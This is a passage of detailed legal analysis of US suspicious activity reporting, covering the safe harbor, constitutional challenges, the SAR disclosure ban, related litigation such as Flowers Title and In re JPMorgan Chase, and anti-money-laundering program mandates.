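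A bank that keeps seeing the same activity may file another suspicious activity report (SAR). In 2000 FinCEN suggested filing a new report at least every 90 days, and many people came to treat this as a requirement to review the customer again after each SAR. Under the later guidance, a bank that detects activity on day 0 and files on day 30 would watch for another 90 days, until day 120, and file its second report by day 150.

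### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have recently tried to discourage reports of little use. On October 9, FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. They explained that a bank does not have to conduct a separate review after filing or document a decision not to file. They added that a cash transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, because a customer who deposits $9,500 may simply have earned that much. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer chose the amount to avoid a CTR.

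These answers left the law unchanged but removed work that banks had taken on because they thought examiners expected it. In FinCEN's announcement, a Treasury official said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources to the most significant threats.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that his department was working on raising the thresholds for suspicious activity reports (SARs) and currency transaction reports (CTRs), and on giving banks credit for how long they had known a customer. The $5,000 SAR threshold dates from 1996, and consumer prices had roughly doubled by 2024. Raising it would reduce the number of reports about small transactions, but banks would still have to judge whether larger ones were suspicious.

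### The safe harbor

A bank that reports a customer for possible money laundering would ordinarily risk a lawsuit for defamation or breach of confidence, so Congress included a safe harbor in the 1992 law. An institution or employee who reports a possible violation to the government is not liable under federal law, state law or a contract for making the report or for failing to tell the customer about it. The protection covers both voluntary and required reports. The statute does not mention good faith, and courts have disagreed about whether to require it.

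In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank* (1997), a customer alleged that the bank had let federal agents see records of electronic transfers merely because they asked. The Eleventh Circuit held that a bank claiming to have disclosed a "possible violation" must have had a good-faith suspicion that someone had broken the law. In a companion case, a different bank had given agents access to more than a thousand accounts. The court required a good-faith basis for connecting the suspicious activity to the accounts disclosed.

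The Second Circuit disagreed in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Co.* (1999), a defamation suit by a former executive. It called the safe harbor "an unqualified privilege" and noted that Congress had dropped a good-faith requirement from an earlier draft. In *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003), the First Circuit also declined to require good faith. The bank had reported a customer for suspected check kiting, drawing on deposits that have not yet cleared. Prosecutors charged him and later dropped the case. The court found that the facts objectively suggested a possible violation, so it did not need to examine the bank's motives. It also noted that a bank could be punished for lying to the government.

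In 2019, the same court applied *Stoutt* to a case in which investors accused a brokerage of reporting them maliciously, and again ruled for the institution. But in 2003, the Arkansas Supreme Court allowed a claim against a bank that a jury had found acted maliciously.

The statute's wording favors *Lee* and *Stoutt*, and Congress amended the provision in 2001 without adding a good-faith condition. But *Lopez* is right about disclosures that identify no violation. A bank that opens its files because an agent asked has not reported anything suspicious, whatever its motives. Courts would avoid much of the disagreement if they first asked whether the bank had pointed to a possible violation, and only then whether its motives mattered.

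The safe harbor also encourages cautious banks to file reports in doubtful cases. Regulators can penalize a bank for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but a customer can rarely recover damages from it for reporting an innocent one.

### Whether the bank is searching for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a private company that looks through someone's affairs for its own reasons does not violate it. But the amendment applies when a private party acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol in some situations and allowed them to do so in others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had removed legal barriers to them, made clear that it wanted them,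 and claimed a right to the results.

Critics of suspicious activity reporting can similarly argue that a bank looks at least as much like a government agent as a railroad that chose to test its workers. Treasury requires the bank to monitor its customers and report suspicious activity. Congress has protected the bank from lawsuits over its reports and forbidden it to tell customers about them.

The government sometimes answers this kind of argument with cases about internet companies that scan their users' files for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires these companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. Several appeals courts have held that the companies therefore act privately when they scan. This answer doesn't work well for banks, because FinCEN and the banking regulators describe monitoring as mandatory, to an extent that depends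 on the institution's risks. Proposals to make AI companies report dangerous users would raise the same distinction between reporting what a company happens to find and being ordered to look for it.

The government has a much better answer in *Miller*, the 1976 decision on subpoenaed bank records. The depositor in that case argued that the Bank Secrecy Act had turned his bank into a government agent. The Court replied that it had rejected this argument in 1974, and that even if the bank had acted solely as a government agent in copying his records and handing them over, it would not have intruded on his Fourth Amendment rights, because he had no protected interest in the records. The railroad workers, by contrast, clearly had a privacy interest in their own blood and urine.

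Under *Miller*, a customer's challenge to an ordinary SAR would probably fail in a lower court today. But unlike the records in that case, a SAR reaches the government without a subpoena and contains the bank's own analysis. Software that compares years of a customer's payments may also reveal much more than a few canceled checks. A court willing to extend *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* beyond location data could find these differences important.

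The Supreme Court has never ruled on the constitutionality of suspicious activity reporting, probably in part because few people can challenge it. A customer usually does not know that a SAR exists, and the safe harbor blocks most suits against the bank. A criminal defendant who tries to exclude evidence that began with a SAR must overcome *Miller*.

Banks could object on their own behalf that the narrative in a SAR is compelled speech. This argument is stronger for SARs than for CTRs because a SAR requires the bank to put its own suspicion into words. The Supreme Court has not considered the argument.

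### Political association

In 2024 the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published staff reports titled *Financial Surveillance in the United States*. The reports concluded that federal agencies had used banks to watch Americans with particular political views after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. According to the March report, FinCEN had given banks material that suggested searching payment messages for terms such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP". Other material treated purchases at sporting goods stores, or of religious texts, as possible signs of extremism.

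The committee also described a list that Bank of America gave the FBI. The list named people who had used the bank's cards in the Washington area around January 6, and customers who had bought a firearm with one of its cards appeared at the top. An FBI official testified that he had the material removed from the bureau's systems because it contained no allegations of federal crimes.

Bank of America said publicly that banks have a legal responsibility to cooperate with law enforcement and that it had followed the law. Treasury defended its contacts with banks as part of the response to the attack. The executive branch's position changed with the next administration. In an August 2025 order on access to banking, President Trump repeated the complaint about the search terms and sporting goods stores.

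A search for a political slogan is hard to defend as a way of finding criminals, since nearly everyone who uses the slogan is innocent. Looking at card purchases near a crime is easier to defend when investigators have other evidence about a suspect. The findings also cover some information that agencies and banks exchanged informally, outside SARs. Whether the safe harbor covers the Bank of America list would be a hard question. Being in Washington that week was not a possible violation of law, so under *Lopez* the bank would need some good-faith reason to connect the listed accounts to a crime.

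The findings provide a more concrete basis for the freedom of association claim that the Court put off deciding in 1974. A customer who could prove that a bank reported her because of a political payment would have a specific injury to allege, but she would first have to find out about the report.

### Home purchases and *Flowers Title*

In 2024, FinCEN tried to use its power over suspicious transactions to require a very different kind of report. Its Residential Real Estate Rule covered homes that a company or trust acquired without a loan from a lender subject to anti-money-laundering rules. For each transfer, someone, usually the closing agent, had to report the property, the parties and the people behind the company or trust, including their birth dates, home addresses, citizenship and identification numbers. The rule exempted transfers resulting from events such as death and divorce,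 but it set no minimum price.

The closing agent's duty to report depended on the type of buyer and the absence of a qualifying loan, not on whether the agent found anyone suspicious. This made it more like the duty to file a CTR than a SAR. Unlike SARs, the reports were not confidential. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and estimated the first year's cost at $428 million to $690 million.

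Flowers Title Companies, a Texas business, challenged the rule. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on March 19, 2026. He started with the ordinary meaning of "suspicious", on which both sides agreed. A transaction is suspicious if it tends to make someone suspect wrongdoing, even on slight evidence. FinCEN argued that the whole category met this test because criminals had used such purchases to launder money. Kernodle answered that criminals have used almost every kind of transaction, so by that reasoning FinCEN could demand reports on nearly anything.

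FinCEN's best evidence came from earlier orders that had required title insurers to report similar purchases in selected cities. About 42% of the transfers reported from 2017 to early 2024 involved a person or company that was already the subject of a SAR. Kernodle discounted this figure for two reasons. The orders covered only purchases above a set price in places FinCEN had chosen, so the figure was weak evidence about the rest of the country, and banks might have filed many of those SARs out of caution. Buyers also had ordinary reasons for these purchases, such as saving interest or limiting legal liability.

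The figure deserves somewhat more weight than he gave it, because it suggests that FinCEN had chosen places where these purchases carried a real risk. But it cannot support a national rule with no minimum price unless the same pattern holds for cheaper homes and other areas, which FinCEN had not shown.

The government also relied on section 5318(a)(2) of the Act, which lets Treasury require businesses to maintain "appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". Kernodle read this as a power over how businesses collect and report information, not a separate power to demand new reports. He compared it to a shop that sells "ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry", where the flavors are kinds of ice cream. He reasoned that the government's reading would let Treasury avoid the limit in the SAR provision entirely by demanding reports on transactions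 that were not suspicious.

The judge based this ruling on the statute alone. Flowers had also argued that, if the Act did authorize the rule, the Act delegated too much legislative power, exceeded Congress's authority over commerce and violated the Fourth Amendment. Both sides agreed that the judge did not need to decide those constitutional claims if the Act did not authorize the rule, and he left them undecided. Congress could therefore respond by passing a law that plainly authorizes the reports.

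A month earlier, on February 19, 2026, a federal court in Florida had reached the opposite result in a suit by the title insurer Fidelity. The judge adopted a magistrate judge's recommendation that found the rule within FinCEN's power and rejected Fidelity's constitutional claims. The Florida court reasoned that suspicion need not be individualized, according to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*. Kernodle agreed, but he rejected FinCEN's claim to have shown that the category as a whole was suspicious. Katten's *Federal District Court Vacates FinCEN's Final Residential Real Estate Rule* (2026) lists a third case, *Corley v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, in which another Texas federal court also differed from Kernodle.

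The Florida case also raised the First Amendment. In *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent*, Vayda and Waugh (2025) summarize the government's position that reporting requirements need only pass rational basis review, the most lenient constitutional test. If a higher court accepted this position, a compelled-speech challenge to factual reports would be very hard to win. The ruling would not necessarily settle a challenge to SAR narratives, in which the bank states its own suspicion.

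Both losing sides appealed, Fidelity to the Eleventh Circuit on April 17 (ALTA, *Fidelity Appeals FinCEN Ruling as Legal Fight Over Real Estate Reporting Rule*, 2026) and FinCEN to the Fifth Circuit on May 11 (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*). Apparently, neither court had ruled by early October 2026. Kernodle's order applies nationwide, so nobody has to file the reports while it remains in force. If the Fifth Circuit decides that the Act authorizes the rule, the courts will have to consider the Fourth Amendment claim that Kernodle left undecided.

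## The ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports

In 1974, when the plaintiffs complained that banks did not have to tell customers about currency reports, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that the banks were "left free to adopt whatever customer notification procedures they desire" (p. 70). The rules did require a government agency that obtained a report from Treasury to keep it confidential and to disclose it only for official purposes connected with the agency's investigation.

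In 1992, Congress barred banks from telling a customer that they had reported her in a SAR. The 1974 decision did not approve this ban, because the Court considered only whether the rules had to require notice, not whether the government could forbid it. The Court's remark on page 70 might help a challenger a little, since it mentioned that banks were free to tell customers while rejecting the banks' complaint. But Justice Rehnquist introduced the remark with "in any event", which suggests it was an extra point rather than the reason the banks lost.

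### Who must keep the secret

According to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, the original 1992 ban prohibited a financial institution and its directors, officers, employees and agents from notifying "any person involved in the transaction" that they had reported it. Congress extended the ban in 2001 to federal, state, local, tribal and territorial officials, who may reveal a report only as their official duties require. It added contractors and former employees in 2011. In 2021 it also prohibited everyone covered from otherwise revealing "any information that would reveal that the transaction has been reported".

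For many years, some regulations were stricter than the statute. In *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002), a federal court in Indiana observed that the statute prohibited only notifying people involved in the transaction, while the rule for national banks prohibited disclosing a SAR to anyone. FinCEN's rule used the narrower wording until 2010, when the agency adopted the broader ban in *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network; Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports*. FinCEN's current rule for banks, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, makes every SAR confidential, along with "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR".

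An agency can fill in the details of a statute but cannot create a prohibition that Congress did not authorize. Until 2021, someone who showed a SAR to an outsider could therefore argue that FinCEN had exceeded its authority. The 2021 amendment weakens that argument because its new clause appears to apply regardless of who receives the information.

### What would reveal a report

The ban clearly covers a document that mentions a SAR, but it also bars a bank from revealing that it has not filed one. In an example from FinCEN, someone suing a bank asks for its records on companies A, B and C, and the bank has filed a SAR only on company A. If the bank hands over the records on B and C but refuses to produce those on A, it reveals that it reported A. For the same reason, a bank may not tell a customer that it has never reported her.

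Most bank records do not mention suspicious activity reports (SARs). A bank may disclose account statements and transfer records because FinCEN treats them as underlying facts. This is true even if an expert could infer from a log of carefully divided cash deposits that the bank had probably filed a SAR. Draft SARs and internal memos about whether to file stay secret, even if the bank decided against filing. FinCEN also distinguished general statistics about SARs from information that could alert a particular customer.

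The ban leaves a bank some room to talk to a customer. According to the law firm Sidley, federal agencies including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in a joint statement that a bank may discuss the facts of a suspicious transaction with the customer and with other banks, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists. The statement followed a June 2025 request for ideas on payments fraud.

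Johnson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argues that a closed account is often the first visible sign that a bank has flagged someone. Johnson describes Bryan Delaney, a New York bar owner whose bank closed his business account in 2023. It also closed his personal checking and credit card accounts, and those of his wife and business partner. The Cato Institute (2026) also complains about banks that suspend an account and refuse to explain why.

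The ban only partly explains this silence, since it allows a bank to describe the deposits that troubled it. But an employee who reveals too much risks a federal penalty, which is worse than angering a customer by revealing nothing. Most banks will prefer to risk angering the customer, so the ban probably also suppresses speech that it does not prohibit.

### Exceptions and penalties

A bank may show a SAR to FinCEN, to law enforcement at any level of government, and to regulators that examine it for compliance with the Act. It may share the underlying facts with another institution so that they can file jointly. Banks and firms in the securities and futures industries may also share SARs with some affiliates. FinCEN did not extend this permission to casinos, money transmitters and others without a primary federal regulator. Under the U.S. Code, certain written job references may include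 facts from a SAR about a former employee, but may not mention the SAR itself.

If someone subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse to produce it, cite the confidentiality rule and inform FinCEN. A commenter on the 2010 rule proposed that a bank that thought a SAR would help it in a private lawsuit could ask FinCEN for permission to show it to the judge in private. FinCEN declined, reasoning that the ban protected more than the bank's interests and that the underlying records would usually help the bank just as much.

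Officials can disclose a SAR in more situations, including in response to a grand jury subpoena or a request from an appropriate congressional committee. Prosecutors can disclose one when the Constitution entitles a defendant to evidence in his favor. Officials may not give SARs to reporters or to people involved in private lawsuits.

Under section 5321, as published by Counsel Stack, the maximum civil penalty for a willful violation is the greater of $25,000 or the amount of the transaction, capped at $100,000. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Section 5322 makes a willful violation a crime, normally punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

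### The reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for the ban is that a suspect who learns of a report can move his money, destroy evidence or leave the country. FinCEN also wanted banks to report candidly without fearing reprisals from customers. In *Cotton v. PrivateBank and Trust Co.* (2002), a federal court in Illinois added that disclosure could reveal how banks detect suspicious activity and could harm innocent people named in a report. FinCEN describes the reports as generally unproven.

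These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The risk of tipping off a suspect is serious when the bank files the report, but it fades once prosecutors have charged him or investigators have lost interest. The privacy of innocent people is a good reason to keep their SARs from newspapers and business rivals, but a poor reason to keep the SARs from the people themselves, who might want to correct them.

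The ban can help protect banks from reprisals, even though a bank that wants to tell a customer about a report has presumably accepted that risk. If banks were free to answer, customers could press them to do so, and a refusal would look like an admission that a report exists. The ban also protects the employee who wrote the report, who may want it kept secret more than her employer does. A right to remain silent would not protect her if the bank chose to disclose it.

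### SARs in private lawsuits

Fraud victims often sue the bank that handled the swindler's money, and they want to know whether the bank suspected him. Presnell on Privileges' *SAR Privilege Restricts Banking Experts Testimony Requires Explanatory Jury Instruction* (2025) explains that many courts have derived a SAR privilege from the Act and the regulations, though neither uses the word "privilege". District courts have held that nobody can waive this privilege, even a bank that would benefit from showing the report, whereas a client can waive attorney-client privilege.

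The privilege can prevent a customer from getting an explanation. In 2016, the Nevada Supreme Court held that records a man had requested from Wells Fargo were privileged under the Bank Secrecy Act. The trial court had dismissed his claim for declaratory relief, according to Justia's *Johnson v. Wells Fargo Bank Nat'l Ass'n* (2016).

The most detailed appellate ruling on the privilege came from the First Circuit in *In re JPMorgan Chase Bank* on August 21, 2015. The plaintiffs alleged that a customer had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at Chase and at a bank Chase had acquired, and that the banks had failed to stop it. Their lawyer had obtained many of Chase's records from a receiver. A magistrate judge reviewed the disputed documents in private and let the plaintiffs use nearly all of them. Chase then asked the appeals court for an emergency order protecting 55 more pages, arguing that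 it had prepared them while deciding what it had to report.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Howard wrote that the key question was whether a document suggested, directly or indirectly, that the bank had or had not filed a SAR. None of the 55 pages did. Most only listed and described transactions, and none was a draft SAR or showed the bank deciding whether to file one. Chase also argued that the privilege covered anything that might reveal its methods of investigation. The court rejected this because accepting it would have hidden most of a bank's investigative file, and because Congress and the regulators had protected only SARs and information about their existence.

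The court also doubted that the ban applied, for two reasons. The SAR behind the dispute had already appeared in public court filings and on the internet, so the plaintiffs may not have been able to "disclose" it. The statute and the rule also identify the people they bind, all of whom belong to the reporting institution or the government, and the plaintiffs belonged to neither. The court did not settle either point, because an emergency order requires a clear right to relief and Chase's claim failed anyway.

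Some district courts had instead asked whether a document came from the bank's ordinary monitoring or from an evaluation meant to satisfy the reporting rules. The First Circuit did not decide whether that approach was correct, but it doubted that judges could always tell the two apart. Banks monitor accounts both to protect themselves and to comply with the law, often with the same staff and software. Asking whether a document would reveal a SAR is easier and follows the regulation more closely.

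In *Camenisch v. Umpqua Bank*, a 2025 case, Umpqua suggested a broader privilege for documents created after a bank begins investigating suspicious activity. The judge noted that the First Circuit was the only federal appeals court to have considered the scope of the privilege in detail. He reviewed the documents privately and found that only some were privileged. Presnell on Privileges reports that the privilege also limited what banking experts could tell the jury and required an instruction explaining the restriction.

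Such an instruction matters because the privilege can hurt either side. Jurors who hear that a bank noticed strange transfers, but not whether it reported them, may assume that it did nothing. A bank that filed a SAR cannot correct them, and victims cannot prove that a bank failed to file one. The underlying records show what the bank saw but not whether it alerted the government, so FinCEN's answer that they serve just as well is unconvincing here.

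### The Edwards case and the press

Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave a BuzzFeed News reporter SARs about Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, and other people and organizations of interest to investigators. Prosecutors filed a complaint against her in October 2018. On January 13, 2020, she pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose SARs unlawfully, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *US Government Continues to Penalize Unauthorized Disclosures*. In June 2021, a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

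The case against Edwards depended on a FinCEN rule that was broader than the statute. When she leaked the reports, the statute forbade officials to inform people involved in the transaction, which did not include a reporter. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Arrest of FinCEN Employee for Unlawful Disclosure of SARs* explains that FinCEN's 2010 rule covered any disclosure its regulations did not authorize. Because Edwards pleaded guilty, the courts had little occasion to test whether FinCEN could extend the ban this far. She said she had tried official whistleblower channels first. A First Amendment defense would have been difficult, because courts give the government considerable power to punish employees who reveal confidential information obtained through their jobs.

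In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on leaked SARs. The reports described transactions worth more than $2 trillion, according to LexBlog. The journalists argued that the public needed to know that large banks kept moving money they had reported as suspicious. Before publication, FinCEN had warned that unauthorized disclosure of SARs was a crime that could harm national security and endanger the people who file them. Prosecutors did not charge the journalists.

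The journalists were in a much stronger legal position than Edwards. They worked for neither a bank nor the government, so on the First Circuit's reading the ban did not apply to them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public importance, where he had played no part in the recording. A reporter who helped an official steal SARs would have less protection than one who only received them.

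This difference makes the ban less effective, because newspapers can print a leaked SAR while the bank that filed it must still refuse to discuss it. Journalists who ask for reports openly have had less success. LexBlog describes a case in which a court held that FinCEN did not have to give the Center for Investigative Reporting documents identifying the real owners of homes bought with cash.

### Closest First Amendment rulings

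No court appears to have ruled directly on whether the SAR ban violates the First Amendment. The plaintiffs in the JPMorgan Chase case made a First Amendment argument, but the First Circuit did not need to decide it.

A First Amendment challenge to the ban would have a good starting point, because the ban prohibits true statements on a single subject and courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions on speech. The government must then show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Banks can claim this protection too. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the right of banks and other companies to spend money opposing a ballot measure.

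The best precedent for a challenger is *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990). Michael Smith, a Florida newspaper reporter, had testified before a grand jury about alleged misconduct by local officials. State law made it a crime for him to reveal his testimony, even after the grand jury had finished its work. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, wrote for a unanimous Court that the state could not permanently bar Smith from disclosing his own testimony. Once the investigation was over, there was less reason to worry about warning suspects or influencing witnesses. The state's interest in protecting the reputations of people the grand jury had cleared was not enough to justify a permanent ban.

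Rehnquist emphasized that Smith had known these facts before he testified. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that a witness's account of what happened inside the grand jury room would raise a different question. The Tenth Circuit adopted this distinction in *Hoffmann-Pugh v. Keenan* (2003). The court let Colorado stop a witness in the JonBenét Ramsey murder investigation from revealing what she had learned by taking part in the proceedings, because she could still discuss what she had known beforehand.

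More recent cases concern companies that receive secret government demands. A national security letter lets the FBI demand customer information without a judge's approval and order the recipient not to mention the letter. In *Under Seal v. Sessions* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the secrecy provisions. An FBI official had to certify that disclosure might cause a specific kind of harm, such as interference with an investigation. The recipient could make the government go to court to justify the order. The FBI also had to reconsider secrecy when the investigation closed or had been open for three years, and a court could require further reviews.

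In 2020, the Third Circuit applied strict scrutiny but upheld orders that barred a technology company from revealing a grand jury subpoena and a search warrant for a customer's data. The company wanted to tell the customer's bankruptcy trustee. The court relied on the traditional secrecy of grand jury investigations and on the orders' one-year limit. It also rejected disclosure to the trustee as an alternative, because investigators would have had to decide whether they could trust him.

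In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), Twitter wanted to publish how many national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013, but the government said the exact numbers were classified. The Ninth Circuit reviewed classified evidence and sided with the government, reasoning in part that Twitter had this information only because the government had sent it the demands. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

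| Restriction | Duration | Decision and review | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida grand jury law (*Butterworth*) | Permanent | Automatic under the statute | The witness's own knowledge | Unconstitutional as to his own testimony after the grand jury's term |
| National security letters (*Under Seal*) | Until the FBI or a court ends it | FBI certification for each letter; the recipient can force court review | The government's demand | Constitutional |
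| Orders covering a subpoena and a warrant (Third Circuit) | One year | A judge issues each order | The government's demands | Constitutional |
| Statistics on security demands (*Twitter*) | No fixed limit | Officials classify the data; judges reviewed the evidence | The government's demands | Constitutional |
| SAR ban | Permanent | Automatic; no review procedure in the statute | The bank's own records and judgment | No ruling found |

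### How the SAR ban compares

The SAR ban looks more like the Florida law than the restrictions that courts have upheld. It starts automatically, never ends, and covers information that came from the speaker. A bank knows about its customer's deposits and its own suspicions before any official does, whereas Twitter had demands to count only because the government sent them.

The government's best reply is that the bank can still talk about the deposits. The ban covers only the report, which the bank wrote as part of its dealings with the government. On this view, a SAR is like the events inside the grand jury room, and the bank has the freedom that Smith won because it can disclose the underlying facts. The argument works well for a statement such as "we filed a SAR on you", but less well for the bank's opinion that a customer seemed to be laundering money. The bank formed that opinion on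 its own and might have held it even if SARs did not exist. It would probably hesitate to share the opinion, because the customer could easily infer that a report had followed.

The ban's duration is harder for the government to defend. A bank must keep its copy of a SAR for five years, but the ban on disclosing it never expires, even if the customer dies or a court acquits her. The government could answer that investigators search old reports for links to new cases, and that a SAR has no natural endpoint comparable to the end of a grand jury's term. These arguments justify a long period of secrecy better than a permanent one.

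The ban covers every SAR from the moment of filing, and financial institutions file millions a year. No official has to decide that a particular report needs to remain secret. Section 5318(g)(2) provides no procedure for a bank to ask a judge to lift the ban. A bank could sue for a ruling that the First Amendment protects a disclosure it wants to make, but it would have to start the case itself, whereas the recipient of a national security letter can require the government to do so.

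There is a reasonable defense for imposing secrecy without individual decisions. When a bank files a report, nobody knows whether it will matter. If secrecy applied only to reports under active investigation, a customer could infer from her bank's silence that investigators were interested in her, which is the problem FinCEN identified with companies A, B and C. A fixed time limit would avoid this. Banks could discuss all SARs after, for example, ten years, unless the government had obtained an extension. Extensions would reveal something about the remaining cases, but much later, when a warning would usually do less harm. A court applying strict scrutiny could reasonably ask why Congress had not tried this.

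The ban is also narrower than the restriction in *Twitter* in that banks can publish overall numbers, as 19 institutions did through the Bank Policy Institute in 2018. Banks are free to criticize the reporting system. A court might conclude that the ban does little damage to public debate, even though it prevents a bank from using its own case as an example.

A challenge to the whole ban would therefore probably fail. The government has a strong interest in keeping new SARs secret, and courts have repeatedly upheld secrecy about active investigations. A narrower claim would have a better chance. The best plaintiff might be a bank sued for ignoring a fraud, years after the swindler went to prison, that wants to tell the jury it reported him. The disclosure could no longer warn the suspect, and the bank would be speaking in its own defense. If the SAR had already leaked, as in the JPMorgan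 Chase case, the government would also have to explain what secrecy still protected.

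## Anti-money-laundering program mandates

Banks must run an anti-money-laundering (AML) program to detect the suspicious customers they have to report. This duty covers who does the monitoring, what rules those staff follow, how the bank trains them and who checks the results. A bank can breach it even if it files every required report, because the law treats a badly designed or neglected program as a violation in itself.

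### From filing procedures to risk management

Banks' duty to maintain compliance programs began as a response to careless filing of required reports. In 1985, Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, and other banks soon admitted reporting failures. The next year, Congress directed the federal bank regulators to require banks to set up procedures for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. The regulators issued their rules in January 1987.

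Treasury got a similar power over financial institutions generally in 1992. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), that year's law let the Secretary set minimum standards for AML programs: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, ongoing training and an independent audit. Lawyers call these the four pillars. Section 352 of the USA PATRIOT Act made AML programs mandatory in 2001.

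On its face, section 352 covered every business the Act calls a financial institution, including travel agencies, pawnbrokers and car dealers. Treasury exempted many of these in 2002 while it worked out suitable rules, and some still have no program duty. FinCEN's program rules now apply to eleven kinds of institution, including banks, casinos, jewelers and credit card systems. The agency delayed the duty for investment advisers partly to tailor it to their different business models, as Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026) explains.

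Another part of the 2001 law led to customer identification rules. A bank opening an account must get the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for individuals, and then verify the customer's identity.

A company could pass that check while hiding the people behind it. FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule therefore requires banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms to find out who owns and controls their corporate customers. They must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the customer and one person who runs it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). This requirement is separate from a company's own report under the Corporate Transparency Act.

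Institutions originally had to repeat the beneficial-ownership inquiry whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in February 2026, except when an institution has reason to doubt its earlier information or its own risk procedures call for another check. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that on November 17 the agency proposed making the change permanent. The proposal would also confirm that institutions may ask about an owner's immigration status. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

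The most important recent change is the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which provides that programs should be "risk-based", with more attention and resources going to higher-risk customers. The Act also required Treasury to publish national priorities, which FinCEN did in June 2021, and to consider several factors when writing program rules, including that institutions "are spending private compliance funds for a public and private benefit". Congress thus acknowledged that banks, which complained in 1974 of being made to work for the government, pay for work that also benefits the public.

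### What a program contains

The details vary by industry, but a bank's program normally has six parts:

- Risk assessment: the bank works out how criminals might use it, given its customers, products and locations, and usually gives each customer a risk rating. FinCEN has long expected this step and now proposes to require it expressly.
- Internal controls: written procedures tell staff how to verify identities, monitor accounts, decide whether to file a SAR and keep records.
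- Compliance officer: a named person runs the program from day to day and needs enough knowledge, authority and time to do it.
- Training: employees learn the rules that bear on their own jobs, so a teller and a loan officer need different lessons.
- Independent testing: someone who does not run the program checks whether it works.
- Customer due diligence: the bank learns why a customer wants the account and what activity to expect, then watches for departures from that pattern.

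These parts depend on one another. If a bank wrongly rates a customer as low risk in its risk assessment, the monitoring software may never produce an alert about him, leaving the analysts with nothing to investigate. The independent tester should catch the mistake, which is why regulators object when the tester also helped write the program.

### How examiners judge it

Federal bank examiners must review the program during every full examination and describe any problems in their report. They rely heavily on a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the banking regulators coordinate their work. If a bank fails to correct a problem examiners have already reported, Congress requires the regulator to issue a cease-and-desist order. A failure in any one pillar can put the whole program in violation.

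The government can penalize a bank for an inadequate anti-money-laundering program without proving that a customer laundered money. TD Bank's guilty plea shows how large the penalties for program failures can be, though it is a mixed example because criminals did launder money there. On October 10, 2024, TD's main US bank and its American holding company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.8 billion. With civil penalties from FinCEN, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the total was about $3 billion.

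According to prosecutors, TD held down its compliance budget while its business grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Nearly all of that money was presumably lawful, though people sometimes quote the figure as a measure of dirty money. Prosecutors identified three networks that moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023.

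The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money as well as to program and reporting offenses. The holding company's plea illustrates the program mandate more clearly because it included no laundering charge. The company admitted causing the bank to keep an inadequate program and file inaccurate currency reports. Neither company asked a court to decide whether the Constitution allows such a mandate, and both gave up that challenge by pleading guilty.

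### The proposals of 2024 and 2026

FinCEN has twice tried to write the 2020 Act's risk-based language into its rules. In July 2024, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2024) proposed requiring every institution to base its program on a formal risk assessment process and to have its board approve the program. Many commenters thought the risk assessment requirement would add paperwork to assessments they already conducted. Credit unions pointed out that their board members were often volunteers, and tribal representatives objected that tribal councils might have to oversee casino compliance.

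On April 7, 2026, FinCEN replaced that proposal with one that distinguishes establishing a program from maintaining it. An institution establishes a program by designing suitable controls, testing and training, appointing an officer in the United States, and updating the design as its risks change. It maintains the program by carrying it out "in all material respects".

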